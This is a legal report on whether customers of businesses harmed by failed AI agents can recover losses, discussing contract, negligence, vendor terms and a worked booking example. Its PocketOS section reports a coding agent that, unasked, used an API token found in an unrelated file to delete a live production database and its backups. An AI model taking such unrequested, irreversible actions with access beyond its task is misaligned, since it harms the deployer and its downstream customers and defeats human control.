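# Compensating Third Parties Harmed by AI Agent Failures in Business Systems

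## The parties, the losses and the case used as an example

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as deleting files or sending payments, without a person approving each step. Businesses buy agents to write code, handle bookings, answer customers and move money. When an agent fails, the business that bought it has a contract that sets out what the seller owes it. The business's customers have no contract with the seller, but they may also lose money because their reservations or payments ran through the systems that the agent damaged.

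Whether those customers can recover anything, and from whom, depends mostly on general rules of contract and negligence that courts developed long before this kind of software was sold. In the United States these rules are largely state law, so the answer can vary by state. Other countries divide the loss differently.

### The chain of parties

Most cases involve four parties. The model developer is the company that trained the agent's AI model. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent; it may have trained the model itself or licensed one from someone else. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations. A downstream customer is a customer of the deployer who has no contract with the vendor.

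Each contract in the chain is between two adjacent parties. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, a company that pays for access to Anthropic's Claude models may build them into products for its own customers. Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, builds on Claude in this way, though a buyer of its size may well have negotiated its own terms. In its *Master Services Agreement* for business customers, Anysphere calls its outside suppliers of AI models and cloud hosting "Key Technology Providers". Signing this agreement gives a deployer a contract with Anysphere but not with the model developer. The deployer's own customers have a contract with neither.

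### Contract, tort and pure economic loss

A contract claim rests on a promise that one party made to another. If a printer agrees to deliver 5,000 brochures by Monday and delivers them on Friday, the buyer can claim for breach of contract, however careful the printer was. Lawyers call the direct contractual relationship between parties privity. A restaurant that buys fish from a wholesaler is in privity with the wholesaler but not with the owner of the trawler that caught the fish.

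A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a promise. A delivery driver who backs a van through a shop window owes the shopkeeper for the glass, even though the two have never met. The tort that matters most for failed software is negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person. The van driver owes that duty to the owners of the shops along the road, but much less obviously to a supplier in another city whose orders fall because the shop has closed for repairs.

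The supplier's loss is pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. If a builder's digger cuts the electricity company's cable and a bakery loses a day's sales, the bakery's loss is purely economic because none of its own property is damaged. If the power cut also ruins a batch of dough in the oven, the lost profit on that batch results from property damage, so it is not pure economic loss.

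The distinction matters because tort law in most places covers physical injury and property damage far more readily than lost income. American states limit negligence claims for pure economic loss through the economic loss rule, whose wording varies by state. Like the bakery, a downstream customer of a failed AI agent usually has no contract with the vendor and has lost only money.

### The PocketOS deletion

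The best-documented case of this kind, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the daily business of car rental firms, including reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

PocketOS was using Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, for a routine task in its staging environment, the part of a system used for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the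 task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete live data.

The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume that held the production database, the live database the rental firms depended on. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted too, because Railway kept them with the volume. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

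Reports differ by a day on when the deletion happened. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday 26 April "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April, the day Crane published his post. But Crane's post places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April, which makes it Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, gives the same date in its entry *Incident 1469*.

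Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time since the deletion, whereas Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. When Crane wrote the post, he had already restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were operating again with large gaps in their data. The missing data was restored on Sunday. Leib reports that Crane credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring it within 30 minutes of learning of the problem, and that Cooper gave the same figure.

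Railway could do this because it had a second set of backups. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up its own. The old command the agent used had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so a full copy of the data existed throughout that Saturday without PocketOS knowing. A lawyer for Anysphere would stress this, because it means the rental firms' trouble came partly from the slow recovery and only partly from the deletion.

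The parties dispute who was at fault, and at least three companies contributed to the result. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and he points out that PocketOS had written safety rules into its own project settings and was paying for the most capable model available. He complains that Railway's tokens gave blanket authority and that its system accepted an irreversible command without a second check. Cooper replied in his statement to ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions.

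Abdelwahab contradicts Crane's claim that Railway had no narrower tokens. He writes that they did exist, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but accepts that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. He also accepts that Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Railway has since added that delay to the route the agent used.

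Much of the press coverage focused on what Crane calls the agent's confession, which the agent wrote when he asked it to explain itself. It lists the rules the agent had broken and includes the admission "I guessed instead of verifying". The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it matches what led to the earlier action. The main rule in the passage also concerns destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Logs of the agent's actions and the instructions it was running under would be stronger evidence in court.

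### What the rental businesses lost

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was also still billing PocketOS's newest subscribers, whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that to take weeks to clean up.

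Sunday's recovery restored the records, but not the staff hours spent on emergency work or any rentals that fell through in the meantime. Crane gives no dollar figure for these losses. They are nearly all pure economic loss, since the deletion damaged no cars and hurt nobody. The only arguable point is whether the deleted records count as somebody's property, and if so whose.

### Who had a contract with whom

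In the terms set out above, Anthropic was the model developer, Anysphere the vendor, PocketOS the deployer and the rental businesses the downstream customers. Railway stood to one side of this chain as a second supplier to PocketOS. (One line in the ABC report describes Cursor as Railway's product, which is wrong; the two companies are separate.)

PocketOS therefore had two relevant contracts, one with Railway, whose standard terms limit Railway's liability, and one with Anysphere. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had signed a negotiated agreement with Anysphere or accepted the standard terms online. Under those standard terms, the *Terms of Service*, Anysphere supplies the service "as is", and a customer who switches on the automatic running of code takes on all the risk of doing so, expressly including outages and data loss. Anysphere also excludes liability for lost profits. Its liability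 cap, the contract term that limits the damages one party can owe the other, is six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

The rental businesses had subscriptions with PocketOS. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that they had any contract with Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway in connection with PocketOS's software. The people waiting at the counters had contracts only with the rental businesses.

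Crane wrote on the Saturday that he had contacted lawyers. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by PocketOS or any rental business appears to have become public, although a small claim in a local court could easily go unnoticed. The quick recovery probably removed much of the reason to sue, and by the following week Railway was working with Crane on improvements to its platform. Cursor, the vendor, has since announced that it is now part of SpaceX, and the technology site tbreak says the $60 billion purchase was completed on 14 August 2026. Cursor now has a much richer owner, but a parent company does not ordinarily have to pay its subsidiary's debts.

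### The booking example

PocketOS is an awkward test of the law because the data was recovered and nobody has published the losses. So this report uses the following invented case, which has fixed numbers and is called the booking example.

A vendor supplies an AI agent to a firm that sells booking software. The firm is the deployer, and its 200 customers are all rental businesses. The agent wipes the deployer's records, and nobody restores them in time to save the bookings. Each rental business loses $15,000 in bookings, for a total of $3 million. Each customer's contract caps the deployer's liability to that customer at a year's fees, $3,000. The deployer's contract with the vendor caps the vendor's liability at $60,000.

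| | Per rental business | All 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings lost | $15,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Most the deployer owes under its cap | $3,000 | $600,000 |
| Loss left if the deployer pays that in full | $12,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Most the vendor owes the deployer under its cap | $300, if the deployer shared it out equally | $60,000 |

If every contract works as written, the rental businesses get back at most a fifth of what they lost. They may get less, because the $600,000 the deployer would owe them equals everything it earns from these 200 customers in a year, and it can recover only $60,000 of that from the vendor. The vendor, whose agent did the damage, therefore pays 2% of the total loss. Its $60,000 cap is not harsh by industry standards. Under Anysphere's online terms, a business would have to spend $10,000 a month to reach a cap that high.

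Each rental business is still missing $12,000, which is the reason to look beyond the deployer. The rental businesses never signed the contract that contains the vendor's cap, so the cap does not automatically limit what they could claim from the vendor on some other ground, though they would first have to find one.

### The order of a claim

A rental business in the booking example would take the possible claims roughly in this order, from the party it knows best to the ones it has never dealt with:

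1. Claim against the deployer under its own contract, and find out whether the $3,000 cap holds.
2. See whether it can enforce the deployer's contract with the vendor, although it did not sign it.
3. Sue the vendor in negligence. This requires a duty of care and a way past the economic loss rule.
4. Look for a ground that the rule does not block, such as damage to property, a careless false statement by the vendor on which the business relied, or a statute that gives rights to people without a contract.
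5. Prove the facts that the chosen ground requires. In a negligence claim these are that the vendor was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the loss was $15,000 and not some smaller sum.
6. Collect the money from a defendant that is able to pay, at a legal cost that a $15,000 claim can bear.

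## Claiming against the business that deployed the agent

A rental business in the booking example would normally claim first against the deployer, the firm that sells it the booking software. The two have a contract, so privity is no obstacle. The rental business has to show that the deployer promised something, such as access to its reservations, and failed to provide it, but it usually doesn't have to prove carelessness.

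A contract claim depends much more on what the deployer promised than on the fact that an AI agent wiped the records. Some software contracts guarantee a level of availability. Others, such as Anysphere's online terms, supply the service "as is", and a deployer with such terms could argue that it broke no promise by losing the data.

The agent's role matters when the agent told the customer something or agreed to something, or when the customer also sues the deployer in negligence. A court then has to decide whether the agent's act counts as the deployer's.

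### Authority, and why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. A purchasing manager who orders paper for a company is its agent, so the company has to pay for the paper.

Whether the principal must honour such a deal depends on the agent's authority. Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority covers what the agent could reasonably take those instructions to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose employer wants an urgent document in a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. The employer never mentioned a price, but the urgency probably made the choice reasonable, so the employer bears the cost.

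Apparent authority depends on what an outsider sees. A rental business chatting with a support agent on the deployer's website cannot know that the deployer has privately told the agent never to offer refunds. If the agent offers one anyway, and the deployer's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the offer, the deployer has to honour it. A deployer can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards by knowingly keeping the benefit, which lawyers call ratification.

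The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to apply these categories to AI agents. It suggests that a permission setting could be evidence of express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a task without stepping in may have given it implied authority.

All of this fits promises an agent makes better than records it deletes. Nobody told the agent in the booking example to wipe the records, and no sensible employee would have thought it was allowed. If the agent were a human employee, the deployer would still be liable, because employers are liable for careless acts that employees commit in the course of their work, including forbidden ones. A bus company has to pay for a crash caused by speeding even if it told the driver not to speed.

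Software is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, consent to anything or be sued. Desai and Riedl point out that legal agency starts with mutual consent and keeps agents in line through fear of penalties, neither of which fits a program. They class AI agents as tools. Daniel Gervais and John Nay reach a compatible view in a white paper summarised in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). They argue that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and could attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without making the system a legal person.

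A negligence claim would differ depending on whether the court treated the agent as an employee or as a tool. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong, whereas the owner of a tool is normally liable only for its own carelessness in choosing, setting up or supervising the tool. If the agent were treated as a tool, a rental business suing the deployer would have to show, for example, that the deployer gave the agent a password it did not need or kept the backups where the same command could wipe them. If the agent were treated as an employee, the rental business would not have to show that the deployer was careless, but the court would have to decide what careful software would have done.

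### Contracts that software makes

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that covers deals between a customer and a program. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that the act applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without human review, which is broad enough to include today's AI agents.

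Under section 14, which Minnesota enacted as *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. A program can also form a contract with a person. So if the deployer's agent offers a rental business a subscription at half price and the business accepts, the deployer cannot avoid the contract merely because no employee saw the offer. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

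Section 10 mainly protects people who make mistakes while dealing with a machine. Someone who accidentally orders 100 licences instead of 10 can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. A deployer whose own agent made the mistake has no equivalent right unless the two sides had agreed on a checking procedure and the customer didn't follow it. Otherwise the deployer must rely on the general law of mistake, which helps most when the customer knew or should have known that the price was wrong. Desai and Riedl mention a company head whose software quoted wrong prices and who honoured them.

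UETA does little for the rental businesses in the booking example, because the agent there made no deal with them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling against a deployer comes from Canada and concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that nobody could claim after travelling. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund on 17 November and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

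In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who justifiably relies on it and loses money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a business serving a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

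Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. (The figure should probably have been C$670.88, because Rivers seems to have totalled the tickets C$10 too low and the reduced outbound fare C$10 too high.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total award to C$812.02.

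The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but Rivers held that it had not proved this defence because it did not file a copy of them. A better-prepared deployer would file its contract. In an online discussion among lawyers, Kelvin Low asked what the terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer. Moffatt leaves that open, which is its biggest gap for the rental businesses because the deployer's $3,000 cap is also a contract term.

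*Moffatt* carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, acknowledges that the ruling is not a court decision, and Lee and colleagues add that it does not bind American courts. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

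Sookman (2024) describes the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and it makes the ruling's central point easy for other courts to accept, since Rivers needed no theory of AI to reach it. The ruling is less helpful to a rental business whose records have vanished, because nobody gave that business false information.

American courts have since ruled on AI systems in other kinds of cases. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using the software. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old chatbot user, without deciding whether the software was a legal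 person. In March 2026, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had entered shoppers' Amazon accounts with the shoppers' permission but not Amazon's.

All three are early-stage rulings, and none involves a business customer's lost income. Frankfurt Kurnit still describes responsibility for AI agents in the United States as unsettled.

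### California's AB 316 and the FTC chairman's remarks

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. This covers a business that deployed an agent, because the business used the AI. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

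A defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning one that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. It may also offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Lee and colleagues stress that the section is narrow and does not create strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. A deployer in California could still argue that the vendor's safeguards failed, that the hosting company stored the backups badly, or that the customer had agreed to a $3,000 cap.

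Foreseeability may prove a difficult issue. A deployer cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen an agent deleting a live database while fixing a login problem. The two arguments rest on much the same facts, and the section does not define the boundary between them. Each well-publicised incident weakens the foreseeability argument, and after PocketOS a deployer would struggle to call such a deletion unforeseeable.

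Federal officials have taken a similar position without a new law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, 2026). He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) applies the point to businesses that use agents. Another FTC commissioner, Meador, had already called chatbots "products like any other" in a 2025 statement on the agency's website.

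Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. The PocketOS case only partly fits this pattern. As Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written rules, though it used only access that people had left open to it. Ferguson's remarks are not law, and a rental business could not sue under the FTC Act anyway, because only the government can enforce it.

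### Caps, exclusions and arbitration

Even if the breach of contract is clear, the rental business in the booking example will probably recover no more than $3,000 of its $15,000 loss. American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, reasoning that the parties may divide the risk as they like and that the price reflects the division. On that reasoning, a customer's $3,000 annual fee does not include insurance against a $15,000 loss. Caps usually cover negligence as well as breach of contract, so suing for negligence instead does not usually avoid them.

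If the contract also excludes lost profits, the customer may recover less than the cap. Courts distinguish direct losses, such as the value of a service that the seller failed to provide, from consequential losses, which arise from the customer's dealings with other people. Losses from cancelled rentals would usually be consequential. But in Biotronik v. Conor Medsystems (2014), New York's highest court let a distributor claim lost resale profits despite a clause excluding consequential damages, because resale was the purpose of the agreement. That argument is harder to make when a contract excludes lost profits by name, as many software contracts do. Under such a contract, the rental business might get back only its fees for the time the service was down, which would be $250 for a month.

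Proving gross negligence is one way around a cap. In Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992), a case about a company that monitored fire alarms, New York's highest court held that a business cannot rely on a clause that excludes its liability or limits it to a nominal sum if it showed reckless indifference to the rights of others. A cap at a fifth of the loss may not count as nominal. A deployer that gave its agent written safety rules and did not know what a token could do, as Crane says of PocketOS, also looks more careless than reckless. One that had already had a near miss and changed nothing would be much more likely to be found reckless.

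California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products (2025). In California, a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but the parties may limit what they owe for a pure breach of contract. A contract could therefore normally limit damages for an accidental deletion.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable. They generally look for unfairness both in how the parties made the deal, such as a hidden clause or no real choice, and in the term itself. Businesses sometimes win this argument, though less often than consumers. In A & M Produce v. FMC (1982), a California appeal court refused to enforce an exclusion of consequential damages against a farming company that had bought a machine for sorting tomatoes. The exclusion was on the back of a standard form, and the salesman had not pointed it out.

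A small rental business that clicked through the deployer's standard terms could make a similar argument about how it made the deal, but the term itself would be harder to attack because a cap of one year's fees is common in software contracts. If it and the other 199 customers all succeeded, the deployer would owe $3 million, five times what it earns from them in a year, and might become insolvent.

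Many software contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, and bar customers from bringing claims as a group. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce these clauses against both businesses and consumers. A court can strike down a clause as unconscionable, but the contract may let the arbitrator decide that question instead.

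In American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant (2013), merchants with a competition claim argued that the expert evidence they needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, though none of them could win more than $38,549. The Supreme Court still required them to arbitrate individually. The rental businesses would need far less evidence for a simple breach of contract claim, but each would arbitrate alone over at most $3,000. Because arbitration is usually private, these disputes would also produce few rulings for later customers to cite.

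## Claiming under the vendor's contract without having signed it

In the booking example, the vendor's promises about the agent are in its contract with the deployer. A rental business that can get only $3,000 from the deployer would like to enforce those promises itself. Normally it can't, because only the parties to a contract can sue on it.

In a few cases, American law lets people claim under a contract they didn't sign. The contract may give rights to an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit, a seller's warranty may extend beyond the buyer, and the deployer may transfer its claim against the vendor to its customers. The value of these claims depends on what the vendor promised the deployer.

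### What vendors promise deployers

The table compares published business terms from three companies. Anysphere's terms cover Cursor, which is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover direct access to its models. The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The exceptions to the cap that ConductAtlas quotes from the newer version match those in the older one. Large buyers may negotiate better terms.

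| | Anysphere | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
| Excluded losses | Consequential losses; all lost data, revenue and profits | Consequential losses, including lost data, revenue and profits | Consequential losses, including lost profits |
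| Promise about performance | Service will substantially match its documentation | None | Service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Outsiders' claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the deployer covers | Intellectual property claims about its data; use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to its inputs or data; use that breaks certain rules | Claims related to its applications, inputs or outputs; use that breaks the agreement |
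| Outsiders who can enforce the contract | Anysphere's affiliates only | No clause | None |

TermScout, which rates commercial contracts against a large contract database, confirms in *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* that a cap of 12 months' fees is ordinary for online software. Under such a cap, the deployer in the booking example would pay its vendor $5,000 a month.

The exclusions may matter more than the cap. Anysphere excludes lost data, revenue and profits "whether direct or indirect", which covers most of what a deployer loses when an agent wipes its records. As the contract is worded, proving gross negligence would remove Anysphere's cap but not this exclusion. OpenAI makes gross negligence an exception to both its cap and its exclusion. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so a deployer would have to rely on the limits that state law places on these clauses.

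The promise to match the documentation is the most useful one in the table. In the PocketOS case, Crane quoted Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive commands. If PocketOS had the Master Services Agreement, it could argue that the agent did not perform as documented. Anysphere would probably reply that the same agreement puts the risk of automatically run code on the customer. Under Anysphere's online terms, PocketOS would have no such promise.

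The best survey figures come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses TermScout's data. In the sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, not much more than the 81% for online software contracts generally. Warranties that the product would match its documentation differed more, appearing in only 17% of the AI contracts but 42% of the online software contracts. A third of the AI vendors offered an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims) for intellectual property claims. Mack describes the AI contracts as a sampling, so the percentages are a rough guide to the market.

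Lawyers who advise buyers recommend asking for more. Business Law Today (2024) suggests warranties of performance and accuracy and a vendor indemnity. Foley & Lardner, writing on Mondaq, recommends realistic caps and indemnities for outsiders' claims where an agent acts without human approval. Such an indemnity could cover the $600,000 that the deployer in the booking example owes its customers, if the vendor's cap did not apply to it. The rental businesses would then be more likely to receive their $3,000 each, but the indemnity would not improve their chances of recovering more than that.

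### Third-party beneficiaries

Someone outside a contract who can enforce it is called a third-party beneficiary. The classic American case is Lawrence v. Fox (1859). Holly owed Lawrence $300 and lent $300 to Fox, who promised to pay it to Lawrence the next day but didn't. New York's highest court let Lawrence sue Fox, although Fox had made the promise to Holly.

Most states now follow some version of the test in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. An outsider is an "intended beneficiary" if giving it a right to performance fits what the parties intended and one of two conditions holds. Either the performance will pay a debt that the person who obtained the promise owes the outsider, as in Lawrence v. Fox, or the circumstances show that this person meant to give the outsider the benefit. Anyone else who would gain from performance is an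 "incidental beneficiary" and has no claim. For example, if a hotel hires a builder to add a wing, the restaurant next door may expect more diners but can't sue the builder for finishing late.

The rental businesses would gain from a well-behaved agent, but the deployer presumably bought it to run its own business better. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in Goonewardene v. ADP (2019), in which an employee sued the payroll company her employer had hired, alleging that it had miscalculated her wages. The court required proof that benefiting the employee was a "motivating purpose" of the payroll contract. The parties' knowledge that employees would benefit was not enough. An employer hires a payroll company to make its own work cheaper and easier, so the employee had no claim under the contract.

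A rental business could argue that an employee can still recover unpaid wages in full from the employer, while its own claim against the deployer is limited to $3,000. That makes its position more sympathetic but doesn't change why the deployer bought the agent. California law governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, so *Goonewardene* would be a serious obstacle to a claim under those terms, even though they have no clause on beneficiaries. Anthropic expects businesses to use its models in products for their own customers, but under the reasoning in *Goonewardene*, that shows knowledge of those customers, not a purpose of benefiting them.

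Texas law, which governs Anysphere's contracts, is at least as strict. In First Bank v. Brumitt (2017), the Texas Supreme Court repeated that courts presume the parties contracted only for themselves unless the contract clearly shows otherwise. Anysphere's agreement lets the company's affiliates, including SpaceXAI, enforce certain terms against the deployer, such as the cap and the disclaimers, and denies rights to everyone else. OpenAI goes further and rules out any outsider's right "contractual or otherwise".

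Courts usually enforce a "no third-party beneficiaries" clause, but a more specific promise can sometimes override it. In Prouty v. Gores Technology Group (2004), Hewlett-Packard sold a subsidiary, and an amendment to the sale agreement required the buyer to give the subsidiary's employees certain severance terms. A California appeal court let the employees sue, despite a general clause in the agreement denying rights to outsiders, because the amendment plainly existed for their benefit.

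To use *Prouty*, the rental businesses would need a specific promise in the vendor's contract, such as a promise to compensate the deployer's customers if the agent deletes their bookings. None of the three published contracts includes such a promise. The OpenAI clause can't by itself remove a negligence claim from a rental business that never agreed to it, because two companies can't sign away a third company's rights.

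Even a beneficiary whose claim succeeds would normally be subject to the contract's liability cap and exclusions. In the booking example, the 200 rental businesses would share at most $60,000, or $300 each, and an exclusion of lost revenue could reduce that to nothing.

### Warranties that reach beyond the buyer

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. Nearly every state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on the sale of goods. It recognises express warranties, which the seller states, and implied warranties, which the law adds unless the seller disclaims them. The main implied warranty is merchantability, which means roughly that the goods are fit for their ordinary use.

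Section 2-318 sets out who besides the buyer can rely on a seller's warranty. The drafters could not agree on one rule, so they offered the states three:

- **Alternative A** covers people in the buyer's household and guests in the buyer's home, if the goods physically injure them.
- **Alternative B** covers any natural person who might reasonably be expected to use, consume or be affected by the goods, again only for physical injury.
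- **Alternative C** covers any person who might reasonably be expected to use, consume or be affected by the goods and whom the breach injures. It can include companies and financial losses.

Alternative A is the most common. Some states wrote their own versions, California left the section out, and Texas left the question to its courts. A rental company that lost bookings can't claim under Alternative A or B, because it isn't a natural person and nobody was physically injured.

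The case law makes Alternative C less helpful to the rental businesses than its text suggests. Minnesota's Supreme Court interpreted the state's version in Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing v. Nishika (1997), a dispute over materials for three-dimensional photographs. The court held that companies that had not bought, used or otherwise acquired the materials could not claim purely economic losses under the warranty. A rental business would therefore have to show that it used the agent. If the agent answered the business's questions inside the booking software, the business has a fair argument that it did. If the agent was a coding tool that only the deployer's engineers touched, as at PocketOS, the rental business used only the booking software.

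Outside section 2-318, many states still require privity when a business claims a purely economic loss under an implied warranty. Texas is an exception. In Nobility Homes v. Shivers (1977), its Supreme Court let the buyer of a defective mobile home recover the lost value from the manufacturer, although he had bought it from a dealer. Unlike that buyer, the rental businesses did not buy the product, in this case the agent, from anyone.

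All the vendors in the table also disclaim implied warranties. The UCC generally allows this if the disclaimer is conspicuous, and an outsider relying on a warranty usually gets no better warranty than the buyer had.

#### Promises made in advertising

Some courts drop the privity requirement when a manufacturer makes a promise to the public. In Randy Knitwear v. American Cyanamid (1962), a clothing company bought fabric that other firms had treated with Cyanamid's anti-shrink resin. Cyanamid had claimed in advertisements and on labels it supplied that treated fabric would not shrink, but the clothes shrank when washed. New York's highest court let the clothing company sue Cyanamid for its financial loss, reasoning that a manufacturer that advertises to attract buyers further down the chain should be liable to them if its statements are false.

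A vendor might similarly advertise that its agent can't delete live data without a person's approval. That promise is specific enough to be a warranty, whereas "the safest agent on the market" would probably count as sales talk. The deployer may well have relied on that promise when it bought the agent. A rental business would have a stronger case than most if the deployer had advertised the agent by name and the rental business had read the vendor's promise before subscribing. Even so, Randy Knitwear bought fabric containing the resin, while a rental business typically buys a service from a company that uses the agent in its operations.

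#### Whether a hosted agent is "goods"

Article 2 applies to goods, which the UCC defines mainly as movable things. Courts have often treated ready-made software as goods. In Advent Systems v. Unisys (1991), a federal appeals court compared a program to music on a compact disc, which people can buy and sell as an object.

An agent that runs on the vendor's servers is harder to classify as goods. The deployer pays for access and receives no copy, which looks more like a service. Where a contract mixes goods and services, courts commonly ask which predominates. Cursor has included a program that the customer installs, but the AI model runs elsewhere. The published contracts all call the product a "Service" or "Services", which helps the vendor but doesn't bind a court.

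If the agent isn't goods, section 2-318 does not apply directly. A court could borrow the UCC's rules by analogy, or enforce an express promise under general contract law. But a rental business would be asking the court to extend the law twice, first to a hosted service and then to a company that didn't buy the service.

### Taking over the deployer's claim

The deployer can sue the vendor because the two have a contract. Assignment transfers that right to someone else, who then claims in the deployer's place. This avoids the privity problem, and the rental businesses would not have to show that anyone meant the contract to benefit them.

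A deployer has little reason to assign its claim if it can afford to pay its customers, but it might offer the claim as part of a settlement if it can't. If it assigned the claim to all 200 rental businesses jointly, they would have to prove that the vendor broke its contract with the deployer. The vendor could use every defence it had against the deployer, including the cap, so the claim would still be limited to $60,000, or $300 for each rental business before legal costs. If the deployer also paid each business a full $3,000, each would receive $3,300, leaving $11,700 unpaid.

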